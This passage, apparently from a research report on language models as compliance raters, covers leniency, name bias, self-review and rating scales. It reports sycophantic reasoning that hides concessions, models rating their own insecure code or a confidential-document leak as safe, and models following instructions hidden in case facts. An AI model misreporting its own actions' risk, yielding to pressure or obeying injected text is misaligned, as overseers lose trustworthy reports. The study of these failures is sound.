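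Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also less likely to follow a document if it had already given its own answer. With no instruction about which source to trust, it followed the false document 99% of the time when the document came at the start of the conversation. This fell to 85% when the model had already answered, and to 72% for the best-known facts. An auditor who asks "What do you know about this lender?" before pasting in the file could likewise make the model less likely to follow the file, so it is safer to start a new conversation with the evidence.

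In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found much weaker obedience when they told six models to answer questions only from a passage. The passage either agreed with the model's beliefs or contradicted them. GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when it agreed with them. Stronger instructions changed overall accuracy but not this pattern. Repeating the passage helped.

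The two results are probably compatible. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from one confident sentence. Sun and colleagues used longer passages that required some interpretation, and some of the implausible ones were absurd, such as advice to treat a toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. Compliance documents are rarely absurd, so a rater will probably follow them if told to. That keeps the company's reputation out of the rating, but it also makes the rater more likely to accept a false statement that sounds reasonable.

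Sun and colleagues also checked whether memory affects a model that marks answers. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human markers less well than the humans agreed with each other (kappa 0.79 versus 0.90). In one case the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer was yes. The response said so and then repeated the advice about sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its only task was to compare the response with the expected answer.

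Here the model's outside knowledge made it too strict, and many people would be glad that it objected. Similarly, in an audit, if the lender protects its logs with an encryption method that experts broke years ago, a rater that obeys a total ban on outside knowledge has to ignore that weakness. It would usually be better to ban only outside knowledge about the company and allow general technical knowledge, as long as the rater states when it has used some.

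### Hiding the company's name

An auditor can remove the company's name from the file instead of asking the rater to ignore prior knowledge of the company. Rating the same file with and without the name also shows how much the name affects the rating.

Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, did this with about 10,000 descriptions of performance from Japanese companies' earnings reports. Seven models rated each text from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). One of them, Qwen2-7B, gave usable ratings for fewer than a fifth of the texts. These are the results for the other six:

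| Model | Name raised the rating | Name lowered the rating | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% | +0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% | +0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% | +0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.7% | 16.9% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% | −0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% | −0.14 |

Almost all the changes were one point. A one-point change could decide whether an individual company passes, but the average effects are small. Hiding the name would make GPT-4o slightly stricter and Claude 3 Haiku slightly more lenient. Even for GPT-4o, the effect is less than a fifth of the model's leniency on the AI Act excerpts.

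These models are old, and the percentages probably overstate the effect because models sometimes change their rating when they see the same prompt twice. Nakagawa and colleagues report no comparison of ratings from repeated, identical prompts. But randomness can't easily explain why GPT-4o raised nearly three times as many ratings as it lowered.

In a newer test, names still influenced a model that was told to ignore them. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave Claude financial data on about 500 large US companies and asked for the 20 best value investments, ranked strictly by the data. On average, seven of the 20 changed when the stock symbols were visible. Some of these changes were surely due to chance, but how many is unclear because the test did not compare two runs with the symbols hidden. But the health insurers Elevance and Cigna moved up in four of the five runs in which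 Claude could see their symbols.

The clearest evidence comes from the model's explanations in a similar test on cancer genes. Claude ranked one gene fifth when it was labelled with a code and first when it was labelled with its real name, KRAS. It justified the higher rank with the gene's "proven therapeutic tractability", which was nowhere in the data. An auditor can check a compliance rating for similar unsupported claims, such as a mention of the lender's security certificate when the file doesn't contain one. Names also mattered more where the data did not clearly separate the candidates, although this pattern comes from only one run for each of four cancers. If it holds for audits, a famous company would gain most in borderline cases.

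Hiding a company's name shows whether the rating came from the file. Cuccarese does not claim that hiding names gives better answers. A reputation can be informative, and an experienced human auditor would look harder at a company with three recent fines.

Other names in the file can also affect the rating. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) added a sentence naming a business model's supporter before asking for a rating of the model's quality. Support from Peter Thiel or Elon Musk raised ratings by about 13 percentage points compared with support from an unknown person. A company could get a similar benefit by naming a prestigious law firm or a well-known customer. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) found that three leading models scored the same document differently under different filenames. A label that referred to a person raised scores compared with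 no label, but otherwise the direction and size of the effect varied with the document and the label.

Some tests of whether names bias ratings found no effect. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), models scored cybersecurity plans written by other models, and the researchers swapped the author names on the plans. Putting the evaluator's own name on a plan changed its score by 0.0 on average, although opposite shifts among the evaluators could have cancelled out. Similarly, GPT models were neutral towards OpenAI in *Value Leakage*.

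Hiding a name properly is hard, and *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) describes a careful method for doing so in stock analysts' reports. A language model finds the company's name, its stock symbol and any mention of the target price. The researchers' procedure then checks these passages against the original and replaces them with placeholders. The researchers also score the reports with only one kind of masking and with none, to show how much each kind affects the result.

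A model may still recognise the company from its size and industry. To prevent this, *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) removes locations, products, industries, dates and every number and percentage, then masks more if the text is still recognisable. Removing the numbers could seriously weaken an audit, because they are often the evidence. A rater can't judge the lender's logs without knowing how long the lender keeps them or what share of events they capture. A reasonable compromise is to replace only the names of the company, its products and its staff. Replacing them will matter most for famous companies, as a model is unlikely to know much about a small lender.

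### When the audited party wrote the evidence

The most serious objection to grounding is that it makes the rater rely on the audited company's own account. The company chooses what to put in its documents, and a rater that uses nothing else can't discover what the company left out.

Suppose the lender meets 60 of its 100 requirements. Its documents correctly show that it meets 50 and breaches 20. They don't mention the other 30, of which it meets 10 and breaches 20. Even a rater that reads the documents perfectly has to decide how to handle those 30.

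| What the rater does with the 30 | Reported as met | Breaches passed | Met requirements marked as breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes them | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Fails them | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves them open for follow-up | 50, with 30 open | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the rater passes half of all the breaches without misreading any sentence. A comparison with experts might not show this error, because the signed error would be zero if the experts read the same documents and also gave the lender the benefit of the doubt.

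The best solution is probably to supply evidence that the company didn't write, such as raw logs, test results, complaints or interviews with staff. This fits the result that GPT-5 mini was accurate with measured scores. But more documents don't necessarily provide more evidence, because the lender's security policy, customer brochure and questionnaire answers may all repeat one sentence by the same engineer.

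*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) had models judge whether claims were true with no report, one report, or up to ten identical reports from different invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims about invented people. They had no way to check claims about these people beyond the reports, and in every condition they accepted true and false ones at nearly the same rates. Duplicated reports can lead models to treat repetition as confirmation. An auditor should therefore state where each document came from and remove duplicates before the rater sees them.

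Another possible reply is to instruct the rater to ignore the company's praise of itself. Marino and colleagues included this instruction, but their excerpts contained too little praise to test it, and a similar warning often failed in *OSReward*. Deleting the praise before the rater reads the file would be more reliable, but the company would still choose which facts to include. The lender can describe its best logging system in detail, without praise, and never mention the old one that handles a third of its loans.

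Treating silence as a finding deals with this more directly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) shows the need for this in a study where a model judged the originality of research proposals. The judge repeatedly used one version's citations of earlier work against it and rewarded another for bolder claims that nobody had checked. Letting the judge search the literature did not solve the problem. The study concludes that when a search finds no match for a claim, the judge should record the claim as unsupported, not merely as unrefuted. In an audit, the equivalent mistake would be to mark down a lender that lists its known gaps and pass one that simply asserts it has none.

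A gap in the file may mean very little, as when the loan applications at Erste Bank referred to documents that the model couldn't open. A gap is much stronger evidence of non-compliance when the company had to document the point and the auditor knows that the file is complete. Otherwise the rater should leave the requirement open and name the document that would settle it.

A company that knows how the rater treats missing information can also fill each gap with a plausible sentence. If the lender writes that it logs every failed login when it doesn't, a grounded rater will find the sentence, quote it accurately and mark the requirement as met. Only evidence from outside the lender's own description, such as a test login with the wrong password, would reveal the violation.

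## Requiring an assessment before the rating

GPT-4o and o3 mini were lenient even when the prompt contained the law and all the evidence, so providing the right material isn't enough to prevent leniency. Another common safeguard is to make the rater write an assessment before it gives a rating. This can change scores considerably, but whether they become stricter or more accurate depends on the model and the prompt. Asking a rater to check its own work in the same conversation can make it more lenient.

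### Four practices with one name

People use "self-assessment" for at least four different instructions to a rater:

| Practice | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|
| Analysis before the score | "Compare the evidence with each part of Article 12, then give a score." |
| Stating gaps or confidence | "List the evidence you would need but don't have, and say how sure you are." |
| Checking for bias | "Consider whether the client's wishes have affected your judgement." |
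| Reviewing a draft | "Here is your rating. Check it and correct any mistakes." |

Prompts often combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

The rater's assessment before the rating is separate from the audited party's assessment of itself, such as a lender's statement that its logs comply. In practice, a rater may mix up the two by filling its own assessment with a summary of the lender's claims.

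### Why the order could matter

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the prompt and on everything it has written so far. Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, express this as a product of probabilities. Applied to a rating, the product depends on the order:

analysis first: P(analysis | file) × P(score | file, analysis)

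score first: P(score | file) × P(explanation | file, score)

A rater that writes its analysis first can base the score on it. For example, it is less likely to give a 5 if it has just written that the lender's file never mentions failed logins. An explanation written after the score can only justify it.

The same dependence can also make a rating worse. If the model praises the lender's encryption at length in its analysis but omits failed logins, it is more likely to give a high score.

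Marino and colleagues asked for the score before the explanation. The explanation had to open by stating the same level of probability, so it could hardly contradict the score. They also tested changing the prompt's tone and removing the text of the law, but they never asked for the explanation first. We therefore can't tell whether the order contributed to GPT-4o's leniency.

Some newer models, called *reasoning models*, write a long chain of thought, usually hidden from the user, before their visible answer, so the score follows an analysis even when it is the first thing the user sees. Two reasoning models, o3 mini and Grok 3 mini, had the highest signed errors of the ten models in that test. Thinking before the score therefore doesn't prevent leniency, although both models might have been even more lenient without it.

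### Experiments that changed the order

*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) reports an early test in which four versions of GPT scored 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). Every set contained at least one problem, such as a contradiction between two dialogues. One version of GPT-4 was stricter when it gave its reasons before the score, averaging 5.34 instead of 3.26, although its reasons were similar in both orders. Both versions of GPT-3.5 also became stricter, while a later version of GPT-4 became very slightly more lenient.

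The prompt in that test included detailed rules, such as giving more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When the researchers removed these rules and retested one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the order mattered less. Perhaps writing the reasons first helps a model apply detailed rules, which would be useful for compliance. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the stricter scores may not have been more accurate.

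Jia and colleagues did have human ratings, and in their test the analysis made the rater *less* strict. Falcon-7B, a small open model, judged whether dialogues from an internal Amazon dataset were satisfactory:

| Order | Good dialogues accepted | Bad dialogues detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating first | 1% | 100% | 59% |
| Analysis first | 39% | 86% | 67% |

When the model gave the rating first, it rejected almost every dialogue. Writing the analysis first made it more accurate, but it then missed 14% of the bad dialogues, which in an audit would be violations. The analysis-first prompt also named four aspects to examine, such as the user's goal and feedback, so the prompts differed in more than order.

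A newer test found that reasons first gave the worst results. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, had three Qwen models rate 700 real chatbot sessions from 1 to 5, and compared the scores with those of experts. The table gives the agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Model | Reason, then score | Score, then reason | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |
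| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |

For the two Qwen3 models, the differences are small. For Qwen2.5-14B, agreement (alpha) more than halved, but the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell much less, from 0.577 to 0.476. Alpha falls when scores are too high or too low overall, or too bunched together, but correlation does not. Writing the reason first therefore probably changed the level or spread of this model's scores. The published figures don't show whether the scores became too favourable or too harsh.

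Sun and colleagues interpret Qwen3-Max's best result as a sign that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. That is a strange conclusion, because the model had to print its score before its rationale, so the written rationale couldn't have influenced the score. The instruction to formulate a rationale before scoring may have helped instead. The rationale was also limited to one sentence. A rater that has to compare two pages of evidence with a legal article might benefit much more from writing an analysis than these models did.

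The three studies made roughly the same change, but the rater became stricter in one, less strict in another and less accurate in the third. An organisation that adds an analysis step to reduce leniency should therefore measure the acceptance rate and the violation detection rate before and after adding it.

### When the rating doesn't depend on the analysis

A score that comes after an analysis may not depend on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested this with seven open models that had to give a legal verdict and name the statute or precedent behind it. The models named the correct authority 67% to 100% of the time, but when the authority changed, the verdict often stayed the same. The verdict changed 43% to 50% of the time on contract questions, and at most 22% of the time on one set of case-law questions.

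Some verdicts may be right under both authorities, so the ideal figure could be below 100%. Still, a verdict that almost never changes can't depend much on the law the model cites for it. An auditor who reads "under Article 12, the logs must record the following events" can't assume that Article 12 determined the rating. The same study hid instructions in the facts of the case, which in an audit usually come from the company, and five models followed them 73% to 96% of the time.

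Reasoning does seem to help when someone in the prompt wants a particular answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models about 3,100 questions with known answers, then asked them again with a wrong answer suggested by the user or by a "Stanford professor". The table shows the share of originally correct answers that changed to the suggested wrong one.

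| Model | User, direct answer | User, reasoning first | Professor, direct answer | Professor, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |

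Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, some of them much less, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic. All six models are old. They yielded much more on questions without a right answer, such as moral dilemmas, and a borderline compliance case may be more like those than like a maths problem.

The remaining sycophancy was harder to see. In the three open models, reasoning written with a suggestion in the prompt had about the same length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone as reasoning written without one. When a model adopted the suggested answer to a factual question, its reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions without a right answer, the usual fault was giving only the advantages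 of the suggested option.

A one-sided assessment is probably the bigger danger in an audit. The rater could accurately describe the lender's encryption and weekly log reviews, leave out the failed logins and then give a 4. A manager might well trust that rating more than a 4 with no assessment, because every sentence in the assessment is true.

Feng and colleagues also measured which answer the three open models favoured at ten points during the reasoning. When the model ended up choosing the suggested option, its preference for that option grew as the reasoning went on, so the reasoning did more than justify a decision the model had already made. When reasoning corrected the sycophancy, the preference faded, but the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. An auditor therefore can't identify the affected ratings by searching the analysis for remarks about the client's wishes.

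*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found sycophancy in the reasoning of five models that answer questions about images. Longer reasoning was not consistently better or worse. On a task that required a lot of reasoning, most of the sycophantic answers became correct again when the researchers replaced the reasoning written under pressure with the same model's reasoning from a neutral prompt. An auditor could copy this by having the rater analyse the file from a prompt that doesn't mention the client or the launch date, and then basing the rating on that analysis.

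### One requirement, with and without a list of gaps

Suppose a rule requires the lender to record every failed login, with its time and account, and keep the records for twelve months. The lender's file contains three sentences: "All access events go to a central, encrypted log. Our security team reviews the log every week. Retention follows our data policy."

The log is central and encrypted, and someone reads it every week, but the rule requires none of those things. A rater that scores before assessing compliance might still give this a 4 because those features sound good.

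Now the prompt tells the rater to go through the rule first and list the missing evidence:

| The rule requires | The file contains | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A record of every failed login | A log of "access events" | Confirmation that these include failed logins |
| The time and account | Nothing | A sample entry from the log |
| Twelve months' storage | A mention of the data policy | The policy itself |

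Given this list, the rater has little basis for a 4. It could give a 2, or leave the requirement open until the lender sends the three items. A human reviewer could also check the list in a minute or two, much faster than checking a page of general analysis.

This case is invented, so it shows how the step is supposed to work, not that it does. The step seems promising because many lenient ratings involved work that looked finished but lacked something important. A rater that must write down what the rule requires is less likely to give credit for an impressive feature that the rule doesn't mention.

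The obvious risk is that the rater will report gaps that don't exist. If it adds an independent audit of the logs to its list, it will mark the lender down for something the rule doesn't require. It can also miss evidence. In *CTRAG* (2026), a system that retrieves passages from documents to check compliance, one method of dividing up the documents led models to report a lack of evidence even when supporting passages were present. Human annotators in that study also accepted some requirements as met because a third party's compliance indirectly satisfied them. For example, if a cloud provider keeps the lender's login records, a rater that looks only for the lender's own log would report a gap.

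### Stated confidence

A rater can also report its confidence, but this doesn't make the rating stricter. If 4 counts as a pass, "4, with low confidence" is also a pass, unless the organisation sends uncertain ratings to a person. People don't always report uncertainty reliably either. Marino and colleagues gave their legal experts a box to tick when an excerpt was difficult to assess, and the experts seldom ticked it, even though they agreed only moderately with each other.

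A model's uncertainty can be measured without asking the model to report it. Jia and colleagues describe a method that weights each possible rating by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model gives the lender's file a 2 with probability 50%, a 3 with 30% and a 4 with 20%, the weighted average is 2.7. This is more informative than the 2 that the model would most likely have printed, but these probabilities aren't available for some commercial models.

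In their study of chatbot sessions, Sun and colleagues predicted each score twice from a model's internal activations, once at a middle layer and once at the last. The typical error was about 0.65 points when the two predictions almost agreed, and clearly larger when they differed by more than 1.5 points. An organisation could use the gap between the two predictions to decide which files a person should read.

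The simplest method is to rate the same file repeatedly, but this takes many repetitions. Huang and Zhang asked models each moral question 21 times, and calculated that a model that gives the same answer all 21 times could still give the other answer up to 13% of the time. Repetition also can't detect a consistent bias, because a rater that gives the lender a 4 every time may be lenient every time.

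### Reviewing its own draft

Companies already ask AI agents to check their own code before anyone uses it, and an auditor might similarly ask a rater, "Are you sure about that 4?" Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that such self-checks can be much too generous. They had models write code or take actions on a computer, then rate the result. They compared ratings given in the same conversation with ratings of the same work in a new conversation, where it appeared as text from the user.

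When models rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working piece got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when a model rated its code in the same response that produced it. Ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code, so the errors were mainly too lenient. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they had just written it.

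The most extreme case involved an AI assistant that leaked confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when it had just sent the email itself. Such large shifts towards leniency were five to ten times as common as shifts the other way.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier summary of this research, reported that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had made them click it. The effect depended on whether the work appeared in the conversation as the model's own output. When Khullar and colleagues only stated in the prompt that the model had written the code, its average ratings typically moved by less than half a point out of ten.

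This suggests an easy fix, which is to paste the draft rating into a new conversation before asking for a review. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget instead had no consistent effect. Khullar and colleagues also tried wordings such as "judge this fairly" in the new conversations, and the ratings hardly changed. A bias check that only reminds the model to be fair could easily have as little effect.

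Those models were reviewing code and actions, whereas a compliance rater reviews a judgement. Huang and Zhang tested judgements by taking moral questions that a model had answered inconsistently, putting its less frequent verdict into the conversation as its own answer, and asking again without challenging it. Models abandoned a bare verdict about half as often as fresh answers would have differed from it, and a verdict with a written rationale only 37% to 40% as often. In arithmetic, written working could make models more likely to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

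Two of the four practices therefore conflict. Writing an analysis before the score may improve the first rating, but it also makes a later review in the same conversation less likely to change a bad rating.

Models are not always generous to themselves, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain what makes different types of merchant a high or low risk for card payments. Each model then scored all five explanations from 0 to 10, including its own. The table compares each model's score for its own explanation with the average score that the other four models gave it:

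| Model | Own score minus the other models' average |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 |

Hiding the names made these differences about a quarter smaller on average but didn't reverse any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the ten models on the AI Act excerpts but the most generous to its own work here.

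Wang and colleagues also asked 26 payment experts to score the explanations. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the experts' on average, and the two models that rated their own explanations harshly agreed most closely with the experts. That agreement could come from general strictness rather than self-criticism, because the models as a group scored too high and any stricter model would come closer to the experts. Each model also wrote only one set of explanations, so a single unusual text could account for much of its result.

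Another option is to have a different company's model do the review. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this on judges that had seen a user's wrong opinion. On factual questions, a review by GLM-5 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts from 65.5% to 89.0%. On questions about which of two answers was preferable, GPT-4o was the best reviewer and raised accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, a large gain but still close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models that best resisted bias on their own were not necessarily the best reviewers, so an organisation has to test the judge and reviewer together.

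### The closest tests in audits

No published study appears to have rated the same compliance files with and without a prior self-assessment and reported whether the errors became more or less favourable, though a few come close. The evidence for this safeguard comes from chatbot conversations, exam questions, code and payment risks.

*AICCE* (2026) describes a compliance checker in which several models debate a verdict before it becomes final. Without the debate, models that reason step by step, such as o1, still did well, but weaker models became substantially less accurate because nothing corrected their first verdict. This supports some form of review for weaker models, although a debate between several models is quite different from one model checking itself. Accuracy and F1 scores also don't show whether the debate corrected lenient verdicts or harsh ones.

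*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) turns privacy rules into checklists and decision trees written as code. The system identifies the evidence, applies the rule and only then decides. The paper reports more accurate assessments, but the system changes several things at once, so the benefit of putting the evidence first is unclear. Its self-check improves the logic of the code but doesn't review the rating.

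The most realistic test of a review comes from financial auditing. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine current models estimate account balances for a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1,950,000. Management gave two reasons for the difference, each accounting for $550,000, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1,400,000. After giving its estimate, each model received either a neutral request to confirm or revise it, or a complaint, without new evidence, from the audit partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief.

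None of the nine models lowered its estimate significantly when the client asked for a lower figure. When models changed their estimates, they mostly became more cautious, and mostly in response to the partner or the colleague. So reviewing a draft under pressure doesn't necessarily make models more lenient, at least in a field with explicit professional rules. But Wang studied how models respond to pressure, not whether reviewing an estimate makes it more accurate.

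A direct test would take little work, because Marino and colleagues have published their excerpts and code. A researcher could give GPT-4o the same 120 excerpts with four prompts: one that asks only for a score, one that asks for a score and then an explanation, one that asks for an analysis before the score, and one that asks for a list of missing evidence before the score. GPT-4o is a good choice because it doesn't reason before answering and was clearly lenient on these excerpts. Testing the fourth prompt would also require a second set of excerpts with important passages removed.

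## Restricting the ratings the model may give

A rater must choose one of the ratings that the prompt allows. If the only choices are "compliant" and "non-compliant", it has to use one of them for every partly met requirement and every missing document. The allowed ratings can therefore change a company's result considerably, even if the rater understands every document perfectly.

### One company, four results

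An invented company faces 100 requirements. Its file shows that it meets 50, partly meets 20 and breaches 10. The file contains nothing about the other 20. Four raters read it without making a single mistake, but they have different instructions:

| Ratings allowed | Instruction for doubtful cases | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Pass the partly met and the undocumented | 90% compliant |
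| Pass or fail | Pass the partly met, fail the undocumented | 70% compliant |
| Pass or fail | Fail both | 50% compliant |
| Met, partly met, breached, not enough evidence | Use the matching category | 50% met, 20% partly met, 10% breached, 20% open |

The 90% is certainly too high, because the company fully meets only 70 requirements even if it meets all 20 undocumented ones. The 50% in the last row is the minimum, and the true figure could be as high as 70%. A board that sees "50% met" without the other three numbers would probably think the company is doing worse than the evidence shows.

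A 3 on a five-point scale can mean "half compliant" or "hard to tell". Suppose 20 requirements are partly met, another 20 are undocumented, and the rater gives all 40 a 3. The company has to change its systems to meet the first 20, but it may only need to send documents for the others, and the ratings don't show which are which.

### Where a bank's doubtful cases went

Voboril's loan-checking prototype at Erste Bank, which tended to flag too much, divided its 396 checks among five verdicts:

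| Verdict | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 | 73.2% |
| Policy exception | 41 | 10.4% |
| Non-compliant | 38 | 9.6% |
| Missing information | 25 | 6.3% |
| Manual review required | 2 | 0.5% |

If the model could have answered only "compliant" or "non-compliant", it would have had to give one of those ratings to the 68 checks that received the other three verdicts. The reported compliance rate could then have been anywhere from 73% to 90%, with no change in how the model read the applications.

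Even the 73% is hard to interpret, because "compliant" also included rules that didn't apply, such as a requirement for companies above a certain size. The total therefore doesn't show how many of the 290 rules the applications satisfied. Several rules also covered the same topic, so one problem in an application could count more than once. A separate "not applicable" verdict would make the total clearer, although the models that checked GitHub workflows used that answer too rarely.

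The model almost never returned a manual-review verdict. The two exceptions involved requirements that were hard to apply, one about when the borrower's owners must put in their own money and one about capital and cash flow. The model should probably have used this verdict more often, since the applications also produced some false alarms, though nearly all the other checks might have been clear.

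### Labels, fifths and groups

Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5 mini place people in fifths of their group. They also tested a five-point scale with labels that companies often use for appraisals, from "unsatisfactory" through "meets expectations" to "outstanding". The model rated people one at a time, or three or five together.

The table gives average ratings of chief executives and errors for job applicants, whose applications had a known quality level. The signed errors follow from the published regressions if the average quality was 3.

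| | Labels, one at a time | Labels, five together | Fifths, one at a time | Fifths, five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, average rating | 3.41 | 3.62 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| Applicants, signed error | +0.71 | +0.45 | +0.68 | +0.19 |
| Applicants, average size of error | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Asking the model to place executives in fifths raised their ratings, although correct ratings on that scale must average about 3. With the labels, about 60% of the executives got the middle rating. The fifths scale moved many of them out of the middle, mostly upwards. Rating executives together had a similar effect, and even in groups of five the model put only 0.8% of them in the bottom fifth.

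Rating five applicants together lowered the model's scores and made them more accurate. Rilke and Sliwka think that comparison corrects whichever bias is stronger at the start, spreading out ratings that cluster in the middle or lowering ratings that are too generous. This explanation fits both results, but there are only two, and the tasks also differed in what the model could compare, with applications in one and only names and companies in the other.

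The two columns for groups of five show how a scale can reduce bias without reducing error. When the model rated five applicants together on the fifths scale, it put almost exactly 20% in each category, as instructed, and its signed error was less than half what it was with the labels. But its errors were just as large on average. It underrated applicants by an average of only 0.03 points with the labels, and by 0.17 with the fifths. The fifths scale offset some ratings that were too high with others that were too low. An organisation that looked only at the spread of ratings, or only at the signed error, would have seen a big improvement.

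A fifths scale is also a poor way to rate compliance with a law. If all five suppliers keep proper logs, all five comply, and a rater that must put one of them at the bottom will invent a difference. Rating files together may also make a mediocre supplier look good next to four bad ones. Comparing files could still help decide which company to inspect first.

### Scales with unused ratings

Labels can leave it unclear what deserves a high or low rating. When Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5 mini rate workers from a measured score, it put 56.5% of them in the middle category of the labelled scale. This crowding disappeared when the categories were fifths of all workers, even though the model still rated workers one at a time. The prompt included the average and spread of all workers' scores, which is enough to estimate where each fifth begins.

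A detailed description of every rating may not prevent central tendency either. Zhang and colleagues described all six scores for the clock-drawing test, from 0 for an unrecognisable clock to 5 for an accurate one. GPT-5 still gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved it and to 26 that deserved a 4, so it evidently used the top score but did not reliably give it to the best drawings.

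Adding 30 scored examples, five for each score, helped considerably at the top of the scale, where GPT-5 now gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that deserved one. The improvement at the bottom was small, from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical wording, in case it was making the ratings cautious, but this lowered the share of correct 5s to 5%.

The effect of central tendency depends on where the pass mark is. In this test, a score of 3 or lower suggests cognitive impairment, so giving a 4 instead of a 5 doesn't change the screening result. GPT-5 correctly cleared 81% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores were even more clustered, cleared only 28% of them but caught 99% of the drawings that suggested impairment. A compliance rater whose scores clustered like Gemini's would fail most compliant companies if the pass mark were 4.

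Some models use only the ends of a scale. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes an agent that rated compliance from 0 to 1, with defined steps at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but every score it gave was either at most 0.05 or at least 0.88. The test statements were blunt, and some declared that fundamental rights did not apply, so the extreme scores were probably correct. But the result doesn't show whether the agent can recognise partial compliance. An organisation should test a model on some partially compliant files before relying on the middle of its scale.

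### The order and names of the ratings

The same five ratings can produce different scores depending on how the prompt presents them. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score chatbot answers from 1 to 5. They then listed the rating descriptions from 5 down to 1, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. These changes altered 16% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, mostly by one point. Reversing the order altered up to 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

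Li and colleagues report no comparison of two runs with the same prompt, so some of those scores might have changed anyway. The changes had no consistent direction. For most models the overall distribution of scores stayed about the same, and agreement with human scores sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Renaming or reordering the ratings is therefore unlikely to correct leniency. It could still change whether a borderline company passes, which is a good reason to keep the wording fixed when comparing companies.

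Examples had a larger effect. Adding a model answer labelled 5 changed 35% to 49% of the scores and generally brought them closer to the human scores. When the example was labelled 1 to 4, three of the models tended to give other answers scores close to that label. An auditor who includes one "typical 4" to help the rater could therefore get a lot of 4s. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by including the same number of examples for every score.

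### Yes-or-no questions

An auditor can ask for a two-way verdict as a choice ("Is this clause valid or void?") or as a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause valid?"). Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared these wordings on legal texts to test whether models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question states. He concluded that, in English, models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

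The published counts support only part of that conclusion. For each English text, one option was a description, such as "valid". The table shows how often five models accepted it under three wordings:

| Model | Chose it when offered both options | Answered "yes" to it | Answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 22% |
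| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 43% |

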